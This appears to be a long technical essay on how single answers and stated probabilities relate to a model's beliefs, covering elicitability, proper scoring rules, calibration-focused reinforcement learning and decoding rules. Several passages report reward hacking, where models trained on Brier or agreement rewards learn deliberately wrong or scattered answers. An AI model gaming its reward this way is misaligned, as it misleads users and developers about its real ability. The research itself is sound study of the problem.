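The Bayes act is an answer computed from a belief and a loss function. A reader has to infer the belief from the answer, and usually has to guess the loss function. For example, the answer 1961 might be the median of the composer distribution or the mode of a different one.

Loss functions that penalize early and late answers differently widen the range further. If each year too early adds three times as much loss as each year too late, the Bayes act is the 75% quantile, the first year by which at least three quarters of the probability has accumulated, which is 1965. If the ratio is nine to one, it is the 90% quantile, 1971. Every year on the model's list is therefore the best answer under some loss function.

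*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) uses a simulation to show how misleading a mismatch between a forecast and the loss function that scores it can be. Four forecasters predict a volatile asset price, which is usually small but occasionally large. The "statistician" knows the process that generates the price and always reports its true mean for the next day. The "optimist" always says 5, and the "pessimist" always says 0.05. "Mr. Bayes" knows the process too, but also knows the loss function in advance. The table gives their average losses over 100,000 forecasts. Relative error is the size of the miss divided by the forecast.

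| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The pessimist, who knows nothing, narrowly beats the statistician on absolute error, and the optimist beats her on relative error. The statistician's belief is perfect, but she reports its mean, which is not the best answer under either loss. Mr. Bayes wins or ties in every column because he changes his answer to suit the loss. If the mean is 1, he reports 1 for squared error, 0.455 for absolute error and 2.366 for relative error. All three answers come from the same belief, though someone who saw only the numbers might think his belief had changed.

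Gneiting concludes that asking for "some" forecast and scoring it with "some" loss function "is not a meaningful endeavor". The asker must either announce the loss function beforehand or name the quantity they want, such as the mean or the median, and score the answer with a loss function suited to that quantity. A user who types "What year was this composer born?" does neither. Under 0-1 loss, which counts a year only as right or wrong, the best answer is the most probable year, but the median would better serve a user who wants to place the composer in a generation.

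Loss functions that fit a requested quantity are called consistent. Let T be a rule that extracts a quantity from a distribution, such as its mean. A loss function S is consistent for T if, for every distribution F under consideration, with t the value that T extracts from F and x any other answer,

E_F[S(t, Y)] ≤ E_F[S(x, Y)]

It is strictly consistent if no other answer does equally well. Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean of any distribution with a finite variance. It is not the only loss function that works, because under mild conditions the consistent ones for the mean are exactly those of the form

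S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

where φ is a convex function, meaning one that curves upwards or is straight. Setting φ(y) = y² gives squared error. So a reader who knows that an answer is a mean can interpret it without knowing which member of the family the forecaster had in mind.

### Which quantities a loss function can elicit

A quantity is elicitable if at least one loss function is strictly consistent for it. Means, medians and other quantiles are elicitable, but the variance is not. If two distributions share the same value of an elicitable quantity, every mixture of the two must also share it, a condition Gneiting credits to Kent Osband. Certainty about 1958 and certainty about 1971 both have a variance of 0, but an even mixture has a variance of 42.25, so no loss function on a single number can make the variance the best report.

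The same test rules out the model's confidence in whichever answer it ranks first, which a user might want even more. Suppose one belief gives 1958 a probability of 0.6 and 1961 a probability of 0.4, and another belief reverses them. The top answer has probability 0.6 under both beliefs but 0.5 under an even mixture of them. The probability of a named answer can be elicited. The probability of 1958, for example, is the mean of a variable that equals 1 if the composer was born in 1958 and 0 otherwise, and means are elicitable. Scoring rules for stated probabilities depend on this fact.

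For a choice among separate answers, 0-1 loss is essentially the only loss function that elicits the mode. Gneiting (2017), in *When is the mode functional the Bayes classifier?*, assumes that a wrong answer never has a lower loss than a right one and proves that the mode is always the Bayes act only if all errors have the same loss. Suppose a model must say whether a mushroom is poisonous and gives "poisonous" a probability of 0.3. If a false alarm has a loss of 0.4 and a false reassurance has a loss of 1.6, "poisonous" has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and "safe" has 0.3 × 1.6 = 0.48. The Bayes act is therefore "poisonous", although "safe" is more than twice as probable. Gneiting quotes the statistician David Hand's remark that equal losses are "rarely what users of classification methods really want", and recommends reporting the probabilities instead of a single class.

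The mode of a continuous quantity is the value where the density, the probability per unit of the scale, is highest. Even 0-1 loss cannot elicit it, because every exact value has a probability of zero and so every answer has an expected loss of 1. In 2010 Gneiting did not know whether some other loss function could. Heinrich (2014), in *The mode functional is not elicitable*, proved that none can if the density is unrestricted.

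The proof relies on tall, narrow peaks. Suppose a model spreads 99.9% of its probability for a composer's time of birth evenly over twenty years and puts the remaining 0.1% on a single hour. The density in that hour is about 175 times as high as elsewhere, so the mode lies there, but the composer was almost certainly born at some other time. One could make the peak narrower and its probability smaller without moving the mode. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler, 2021) explains that no number of observations can guarantee one near the mode, and that a loss function scores answers only against observations.

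Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler doubted that such hidden peaks matter much in applied work, where a continuous density with one peak is usually a reasonable assumption. They proved that the mode is not elicitable under that assumption either. Their proof compares two nearly flat densities on the same interval, one with a slight peak at x₁ and the other at x₂. A loss function that elicited the mode would give x₁ the lower expected loss under the first density and x₂ the lower expected loss under the second. As both peaks shrink, however, the densities approach the same flat distribution, so in the limit the two answers must have equal expected losses. By repeating the argument over many intervals, they show that the loss cannot depend on the answer, apart from a negligible set of cases, and so cannot elicit the mode.

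The variance can't be elicited directly, but it can be calculated from the means of Y and Y², which can. In *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, Dearborn and Frongillo (2018) proved that the mode of a continuous distribution can't be recovered in a similar way from any finite list of elicitable quantities that meet a certain technical condition. The mean, the median and nearly all other common examples meet it.

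If a loss function counts an answer as right whenever it falls within a distance c of the truth, the Bayes act is the midpoint of the interval of length 2c that holds the most probability, which can differ slightly from the mode. This midpoint approaches the mode as c shrinks, a property that *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt, 2019) calls asymptotic elicitability. With limited data, a small c can perform badly because few observations fall inside any one interval. Dearborn and Frongillo describe an experiment by Heinrich that used a two-peaked distribution and six values of c. For every value, the estimate landed closer to the true mode than to the lower peak in at most 438 of 1,000 trials.

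Despite Heinrich's theorem, 0-1 loss still elicits a model's most probable year, because years are discrete values, as are texts built from a finite vocabulary. But the most probable answer depends on how finely the question divides the possibilities. The model gives the 1950s a probability of 0.40, the 1960s 0.45 and the 1970s 0.15, and its most probable single year is 1958. It should therefore answer 1958 when asked for the year and the 1960s when asked for the decade, even though its beliefs are the same. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) describes a related defect of the mode for beliefs about several unknowns, because the most probable combination need not contain the most probable value of each unknown. The mean does not have this problem.

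Accepting approximate answers has a similar effect. If a quizmaster accepts any year within two years of the truth, the best answers are 1959 and 1960, even though the model assigns no probability to either. Each is within two years of both 1958 and 1961, so each has a 0.65 probability of being accepted.

Eliciting a belief is harder when the reward can't depend on the unknown quantity itself. *Elicitability* (2025) studies rewards that depend on data from an experiment instead. A few data points are sometimes enough to elicit a person's mean belief, but eliciting the mode or the median takes as much data as eliciting the full distribution.

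### One mode, many beliefs

Even if a reader knows that 1958 is the mode, it could come from any of the following beliefs.

| Belief | 1958 | 1961 | 1965 | 1971 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer example | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1961 | 1962.1 |
| Nearly certain | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1958 | 1958.2 |
| Nearly even | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1961 | 1963.6 |
| Two rival dates | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 1965 | 1964.3 |

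If the four models are calibrated, the same answer is right 97% of the time when one model gives it and 26% of the time when another does. The probability of the leading year can be as low as just over 0.25 with four candidates and just over 0.01 with a hundred.

The median and the mean also discard information about the belief. The composer example and the nearly even belief have the same mode and median, but their means differ by about a year and a half. Asking for several of these quantities narrows the possibilities if the reader knows which is which. For example, someone given a mode of 1958, a median of 1961 and a mean of 1962.1 could infer that the probability trails off towards later years. Without labels, the three numbers would look like contradictory answers.

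A single draw is even weaker evidence, because all four models could produce 1958 by chance, and so could a model that assigned a far higher probability to some other year.

### Single numbers from human forecasters

Researchers can sometimes compare a person's single answer with the belief behind it. The Survey of Professional Forecasters asks economists for point predictions of US growth and inflation, and also for probabilities over ranges of possible values. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009) compared the two in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*. Most point predictions were quite close to the middle of the forecaster's own distribution. Those that weren't tended to be more favourable about the economy than the forecaster's mean, median or mode.

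The forecasters may have been more optimistic when naming one number than when assigning probabilities, or they may have considered being too pessimistic a worse error than being too optimistic. In the second case, an optimistic prediction would be a rational choice of quantile from their probability distribution. The survey can't distinguish these explanations because forecasters weren't told what would make one prediction better than another. The difference between their predictions and their probabilities was visible only because the survey collected both.

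Dimitriadis and colleagues developed a way to infer whether people report means, medians or modes, using only their point forecasts and the outcomes. If the forecasts are means, the errors should average zero and be uncorrelated with anything the forecaster knew at the time. If they are medians, they should be too high as often as too low, whatever the forecaster knew. The test for the mode uses the interval method with a shrinking width. These tests cannot distinguish the mean, median and mode when beliefs are symmetrical, because the three are then equal.

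They applied the tests to nearly 4,000 answers to a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey asking what people expect to earn in four months. The answers were compatible with modes but not with means or medians, which suggests that people named the outcome they thought most likely. Forecasts of economic growth by Federal Reserve staff were compatible with means but not with medians or modes, as one would expect from econometric models built around the mean. The two groups thus seem to have reported different features of their beliefs in response to similar requests for a single number.

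Dimitriadis and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Kröger and Pierrot in which participants asked to summarise a distribution as one number most often chose the mode. They also cite a 1964 experiment by Peterson and Miller, whose participants could report modes and medians accurately when rewarded appropriately but had trouble with means. In the income survey, tests on younger respondents with below-median incomes rejected the mean, the median, the mode and every weighted average of the three as explanations of their answers.

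## Scoring rules that reward honest probabilities, and what training rewards

A reader who gets only a year as an answer learns little about the belief behind it. A stated probability can convey much more, but only if the forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating, and statisticians have designed scoring rules to ensure this. These rules also help explain what each stage of a language model's training encourages.

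### The Brier score and the log score

A scoring rule S(q, a) gives a penalty for stating the probability q when the outcome is a, with a = 1 if the answer was right and a = 0 if it was wrong. The rule is proper if a forecaster with credence p can't lower the expected penalty by stating some other number:

p S(p, 1) + (1 − p) S(p, 0) ≤ p S(q, 1) + (1 − p) S(q, 0) for every q

A scoring rule is strictly proper if reporting any number other than p has a higher expected penalty than reporting p. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) gives the Brier, log and spherical scores as examples. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score in 1950 for judging weather forecasts, and the statistician I. J. Good proposed the log score in 1952.

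For a single answer, the Brier score is (q − a)². Its expected value is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The expected penalty is lowest when the stated probability q equals the credence p, just as expected squared error for a year is lowest at the mean. If the credence in 1958 is 0.40, stating 0.40 has an expected penalty of 0.24. Stating 0.90 adds (0.90 − 0.40)² = 0.25, for a total of 0.49.

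The log score is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, so its expected value is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). The slope with respect to q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the minimum is again at q = p.

The table gives expected penalties for a forecaster with a credence of 0.40. The last column uses the absolute gap between q and a, which is not a proper scoring rule.

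| Stated probability | Brier score | Log score | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | infinite | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 0.90 | 0.49 | 1.42 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.60 | infinite | 0.60 |

A forecaster scored by the absolute gap between its stated probability and the outcome does best by stating 0 whenever it thinks an answer is more likely wrong than right. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that one recent training method rewards confidence using an absolute difference, so it doesn't necessarily encourage calibration.

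Proper scores belong to the family of loss functions that elicit a mean, because p is the mean of a. In that family's formula, φ(y) = y² gives the Brier score and φ(y) = y ln y + (1 − y) ln(1 − y) gives the log score. Leonard Savage described this link between proper scores and convex functions in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery treated it more generally in 2007.

### Honest reports of mistaken beliefs

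The proof compares the forecaster's options using the forecaster's own p, so it holds even if p is inaccurate. In the case of the copied misprint, the model has a credence of 0.95 in the year it gives, but such answers are right on only 10% of similar questions. Calculated from the model's credence, the expected Brier penalty is 0.05 for stating 0.95 and 0.77 for stating 0.10, so stating 0.95 looks better. The actual average penalty would be 0.81 for stating 0.95 and 0.09 for stating 0.10. The higher penalty results from the model's mistaken credence, which more honest reporting would not have corrected.

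A proper score penalises a forecaster for concealing useful knowledge, even if the forecaster's reports are calibrated. The imitator, which always stated 0.60, has an average Brier penalty of 0.24. Stating its real credences of 0.30 and 0.90 would reduce this to 0.15.

### Pretraining scores predictions of text

Pretraining applies the log score to every token in the training text. The penalty for a text is

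−ln P(w₁) − ln P(w₂ | w₁) − … − ln P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

and training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty, which engineers call the cross-entropy loss. Aboulalaâ notes that the log score is essentially the only strictly proper rule that is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to what actually happened. This allows the penalty for a whole text to split into one term per token by the chain rule.

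Suppose many passages in the training text give the composer's birth year, and the years 1958, 1961, 1965 and 1971 appear in the proportions 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15. A model that matches these proportions has an average penalty of 1.32 for the year. A model that gives 1958 a probability of 0.90 and divides the rest equally among the other three years has an average penalty of 2.08. Pretraining therefore rewards honest probabilities about what text comes next, not about what is true.

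Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a simple argument for why this training should produce a form of calibration. Suppose we multiply the probability of every text that a model places above some fixed probability threshold by a factor s, then rescale all probabilities to sum to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the loss equals the total probability the model gives these texts minus their actual share of the training distribution. If the model gives them 0.50 and their share is 0.40, shrinking their probabilities slightly would reduce the loss. Training should remove errors that are this easy to correct, so in a well-trained base model the two totals should be close. The argument covers only one threshold at a time, so it doesn't guarantee low ECE.

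Honest predictions of text can still lead to false answers. A base model that never learned someone's birthday spreads its probability over many dates, and plain sampling then picks one that is almost certainly wrong. In a simplified setting where the facts follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated base model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. It could avoid these errors by always writing "I don't know", but that would predict the training text poorly. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a follow-up in *Nature* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), concludes that a model that has learned not to invent facts should be poorly calibrated in this sense.

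### What a reward for correct answers does to the probabilities

Post-training often rewards a model with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let π₀(y) be the probability the starting model gives to answer y, π(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the average reward for y. If developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, training maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

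The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The number β sets its weight. To find the optimum, define

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes these probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π\*(y))

The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum is again a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, at π = π\*. The trained model therefore satisfies π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β).

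Now suppose the composer question is one of many that the model can't tell apart, so training can't teach it the individual years. Training can only teach the model that its leading candidate gets an average reward of 0.40, its second 0.25, and so on. With these averages as rewards, the optimal probabilities are as follows.

| Answer | Before training | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
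| 1958 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.81 | over 0.999 |
| 1961 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.11 | under 0.001 |
| 1965 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.05 | under 0.001 |
| 1971 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.02 | under 0.001 |

With β = 0.1, plain sampling returns 1958 about 81% of the time, up from 40%. Two independent draws agree 67% of the time instead of 28.5%. A user who took the agreement as a sign of knowledge would be misled, because the model has no new evidence about the composer. A single draw does become more accurate and is now right 36.6% of the time, close to the 40% that greedy decoding achieved both before and after training.

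Some developers, including Damani and colleagues, train their models with no penalty (β = 0), and the optimum then puts all the probability on the best answer. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) makes the general point that a reward of 1 or 0 optimizes for accuracy and isn't a proper score, so we should expect the overconfidence that many tuned models show.

A small change to the reward would keep the frequencies calibrated. *Narrow Decision Models* describes an open reimplementation of a commercial model called Jev, in which the program draws an answer and sets the reward to the answer's correctness minus the probability the model gave it. On average, this moves the probabilities in the direction that reduces the Brier score. Once the probability of 1958 had reached 0.81, the average reward for drawing it would be 0.40 − 0.81 = −0.41, while the average for 1961 would be 0.25 − 0.11 = 0.14.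 Training would therefore move probability back to 1961 until each answer's frequency matched its chance of being right. The method suits tasks with a short list of options, since the program needs the probability of a whole answer rather than of one wording.

### Scoring with a confidence threshold

Rewards for correctness also discourage a model from admitting that it doesn't know. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading. The 2026 paper gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answered more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

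Their remedy is to state a threshold t in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model with credence p in its best answer expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

from giving it, which is positive exactly when p > t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. (The 2025 preprint prints 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) The 2026 paper shows that one can get the same incentives by giving a credit of t for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer.

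With a credence of 0.40, the model should answer 1958 at t = 0.25, where the expected score for answering is 0.20 points, and decline at t = 0.5, where it is −0.20. From these two responses, a reader could infer that the model's credence lies between 0.25 and 0.5. A single response shows only whether the credence is above or below one threshold. At t = 0.5, for example, the model would answer "1958" whether its credence was 0.51 or 0.99. *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) objects to threshold scoring for this reason, and adds that such scoring ignores whether the model's remaining probability is on wrong answers or on "I don't know".

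These inferences assume that the model follows the rule, and there is good evidence that many models don't. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. At t = 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered the rate by 5.5 points. Some versions declined questions at one threshold and answered them at a higher one, which a model with fixed credences would not do if it followed the rule.

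The larger models in the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, abstained more as the threshold rose. But Moon reports that at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored worse than a model that always abstained. An abstention from any of these models could reflect the prompt's wording as much as a low credence.

Developers can also use such penalties in training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that a fixed penalty trains a model for only one threshold. TruthRL, an earlier method, used a penalty of 1, so its models learned to answer at a credence above 0.5. Another earlier method, Reinforced Hesitation, trained a separate model for each penalty. Putting several thresholds in the training prompts doesn't fully solve the problem. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model at four thresholds, and it answered less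 often as t rose, but its decisions didn't match the rule closely enough to pass a test specified in advance. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cautions that the score provides an incentive but cannot ensure that a model knows its chance of being right.

A stated probability avoids the choice of threshold, because a program can compare the number with any t afterwards. The two approaches are closely related. Multiply the points by 1 − t, so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one costs t, and suppose the program accepts an answer whenever the stated probability q exceeds t. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the score is q − q²/2 for a right answer and −q²/2 for a wrong one. Doubling both gives

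2qa − q² = a − (q − a)²

which is 1 point for correctness minus the Brier score. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives this formula as a training reward. Weighting some thresholds more heavily than others gives other proper scores.

### Training a model to state its confidence

The point awarded for a correct answer matters because training affects the model's answer as well as its stated probability. Under the Brier score alone, answering 1958 and honestly stating 0.40 has an expected penalty of 0.24, while answering "Basingstoke", which is certain to be wrong, and stating 0 has a penalty of 0. A model trained this way could learn to give answers that are certain to be wrong, since it can be perfectly calibrated about them.

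With the extra point, a model that honestly states p earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. This is 0.16 for 1958, 0.06 for 1961 and 0 for "Basingstoke", so the best policy is to give the most probable answer and state its probability. Damani and colleagues prove this result and show that it extends to other bounded proper scores if the point for correctness is large enough. The result fails for the log score, whose penalties have no upper limit. Under that score, answering 1958 with an honest 0.40 earns 0.40 − 0.67 = −0.27 on average, which is again less than the 0 for "Basingstoke". The same is true of any answer with a credence below about 0.65.

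Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking, and find that it can occur when models train on ordinary datasets. They also show that rewards which are all highest when a model reports its confidence honestly can still differ in how heavily they penalise overstatement and understatement. The models they trained tended to err in the direction their reward penalised less.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used the log score safely by training the model's stated confidence but not its answers. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered a trivia question, then stated its confidence from 0 to 10. The program kept the corresponding probability slightly away from 0 and 1 when calculating the score, to prevent infinite penalties. On the TriviaQA dataset, ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. Before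 training, the model had mostly stated a confidence of 8 or more. Measuring agreement among several sampled answers, without training, gave an ECE of 0.113 and an AUROC of 0.82.

The improvement carried over unevenly to other subjects. On medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On common-sense questions, ECE worsened slightly from 0.282 to 0.293, though AUROC improved from 0.54 to 0.64.

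Damani and colleagues trained the answer and the confidence together, rewarding correctness minus the Brier score, a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). They started with Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, and 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The model reasoned, answered, analysed its uncertainty and then stated a probability. The table compares this model with one rewarded only for correctness, and includes results for six datasets not used in training.

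| Model and signal | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other datasets: ECE | Other datasets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated probability | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward, stated probability | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, token probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLCR, stated probability | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

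RLCR greatly reduced the ECE with almost no loss of accuracy. In a separate experiment on mathematics problems, ECE was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the correctness reward. Most of the gain came from the reward rather than the written analysis, since asking the correctness-trained model for the same analysis reduced its HotpotQA ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The correctness-trained model's token probabilities separated right from wrong HotpotQA answers slightly better than RLCR's stated probabilities did, but they were far too high. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, so it gives the answer's tokens probabilities near 1 by the time it writes them.

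An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar subjects is still large. On those subjects, when the model answered the same question several times, the probabilities it gave to competing answers also added up to more than 1.

Later work extends this approach. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains models to give distributions over answers instead of a single answer. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a Brier score to the probabilities of the tokens that express confidence. It proves that the optimal model puts all its probability on the token closest to its true chance of being right. If that chance is 0.40, the model should write "40%" every time. In theory, greedy decoding and sampling would then return the same accurate number, whereas putting all the probability on one year as the answer removes the information about the other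 years.

These rewards all depend only on the stated number and whether the answer was right, so they can favour a calibrated but unfaithful report, such as 0.10 written beside a misprint that the model would still bet on at 0.95. Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that training helps a model express information about truth that its internal activity already contains. Their probe of that activity had an ECE of 0.019, slightly better than the stated numbers, and an AUROC of 0.82. The information was therefore available, but the stated numbers could have come from other cues, such as how obscure the question seemed.

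### Rewarding agreement among samples

Developers can instead train a model so that the spread of its sampled answers indicates how likely they are to be correct. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, argue that RLCR trains a way of reporting confidence rather than the underlying uncertainty. The model they trained with RLCR often stated different probabilities in replies that gave the same answer.

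Calibration with Semantic Reward is a training method that samples eight replies to each question. A correct reply gets one point plus the share of the other replies that agree with it. A wrong reply gets only the share that disagree with it. This should train the model to give correct answers that agree with each other and wrong answers that differ. The weight of the agreement reward rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training.

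Yu and colleagues calculate confidence by grouping sampled answers by meaning and taking exp(−H), where H is the entropy of the groups' frequencies, −Σ p ln p. If all the samples have the same meaning, the confidence is 1. For the original composer distribution it is 0.27, lower than the most likely year's probability of 0.40, because the measure also depends on how the remaining probability is spread.

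After training on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, a Llama model's ECE on that dataset fell from 0.295 to 0.098, and its AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.91. Its accuracy rose from 19% to 27%, compared with 31% for a model rewarded only for correctness. Averaged over four datasets, the agreement method's ECE was 0.108, compared with 0.163 for RLCR and 0.197 for Rewarding Doubt. The comparison is not quite equal, because the agreement method used sixteen sampled answers per question and the other two used a single greedy answer. Sixteen short answers still required fewer tokens than one RLCR reply with its reasoning, although grouping them by meaning took up to 120 comparisons by another model.

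Like the Brier score, the agreement reward must be combined with the point for correctness. When Yu and colleagues removed that point, accuracy fell to about 3% within 2,000 training examples, because a model can earn the full agreement reward by giving a different wrong answer every time.

Even with the point for correctness, the reward does not make agreement equal to the chance of being right. Suppose the two parts have equal weight, and the model faces many questions that it can't tell apart, on which its best answer is right 60% of the time. If it always gives that answer, it averages 0.6 for correctness and 0.6 for agreement, a total of 1.2. Scattered wrong answers score a total of 1. The best policy is therefore complete agreement, which implies a confidence of 1 on questions where the model is right only 60% of the time. If the best answer is right 40% of the time, always giving it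 scores 0.8, so scattered wrong answers score higher. If a model fully optimised this reward, its agreement would show only whether its chance of being right was above or below one half. The low ECE that Yu and colleagues measured is therefore an experimental result that the reward does not guarantee.

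## Choosing the most probable output

Greedy decoding, beam search and majority voting are all meant to find the most probable output, but each maximises a different probability. A rule can therefore maximise its probability and still return an answer that is the second most probable under the model's distribution.

### Tokens, strings, meanings and answers

Suppose a user asks which city the composer was born in, and the model has five possible replies.

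| Reply | Probability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "New York" | 0.20 | New York |
| "New York City" | 0.20 | New York |
| "NYC" | 0.15 | New York |
| "Boston" | 0.35 | Boston |
| "Chicago" | 0.10 | Chicago |

The most probable string is "Boston", at 0.35. The most probable meaning is New York, at 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.55, but that probability is split among three wordings. An exact search for the most probable string would therefore return "Boston".

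Greedy decoding does not search for either of these. If "New" is a token of its own, it has a probability of 0.40 as the first token, ahead of "Boston" at 0.35. Greedy decoding writes "New", then "York", after which stopping and adding "City" are equally probable. Either way, the resulting string has a probability of 0.20 and is not the most probable one. It names the most probable city only because two of that city's three wordings begin with the same token, and if all three had begun differently, greedy decoding would have written "Boston".

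When a model reasons before it replies, a decoding rule can also choose the most probable final answer, which is the mode of the answer distribution. This may differ from the answer in the most probable complete output. Suppose the model has three possible reasoning traces. One has a probability of 0.40 and ends with the answer Boston, and the other two have a probability of 0.30 each and end with New York. The most probable complete output gives Boston, but the most probable final answer is New York, at 0.60.

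### Surface-form competition

The splitting of probability among wordings first attracted attention in multiple-choice tests, where a program scored each listed option by its string probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named the problem. In one of its examples, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option listed is "whirlpool bath". A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is equally sensible but isn't listed, and so score "whirlpool bath" below a bad option such as "puddle". When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 scored "USA" above "Canada", but it scored "Canada" higher when the list had "U.S. of A." instead of "USA".

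Holtzman and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each option's probability by its probability after a generic prompt:

score(y) = P(y | question) / P(y | generic prompt)

An unusual phrase such as "whirlpool bath" has a low probability after either prompt, so the ratio removes much of the penalty for being unusual. With the largest GPT-3 model, the ratio raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on a set of science questions (OpenBookQA) and from 61.0% to 66.7% on a common-sense test, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easy part of ARC, another set of science questions. The ratio also doesn't report confidence, because it measures how much the question raises a phrase's probability, and a phrase can become a hundred times more probable and still be improbable.

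*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the competition directly. For each listed option, it takes the total probability of all wordings with that meaning, subtracts the probability of the listed wording, and adds up the differences. If a test listed "New York City", "Boston" and "Chicago", the result would be 0.55 − 0.20 = 0.35. According to the paper, competition can't change the model's choice if the total probability of all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. Here the unlisted strings have 0.35 and the gap is 0.15, so competition can change the choice, and it does. Constraining the model to answer with the listed options can shrink the unlisted share, but according to the paper's title, this doesn't always make the model more accurate.

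### Exact search in translation models

With longer outputs, the most probable string can be much worse than a less probable one. Researchers established this around 2019 using neural translation systems, which were far smaller than current chatbots and only translated text. Those systems used beam search to approximate the most probable translation, and engineers had noticed that wider beams often made the translations worse.

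Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built a search guaranteed to find the most probable translation. It relied on the fact that adding a token can only lower a string's probability. The search explored partial translations one branch at a time and abandoned any that was less probable than the best complete translation found so far, starting with the beam search result. They used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German. In the table, BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

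| Search | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search, width 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

Stahlberg and Byrne found that the most probable translation was empty for more than half of the sentences. Beam search scored well because it usually failed to find the most probable translation, and they concluded that translation systems need "just the right amount of beam search errors".

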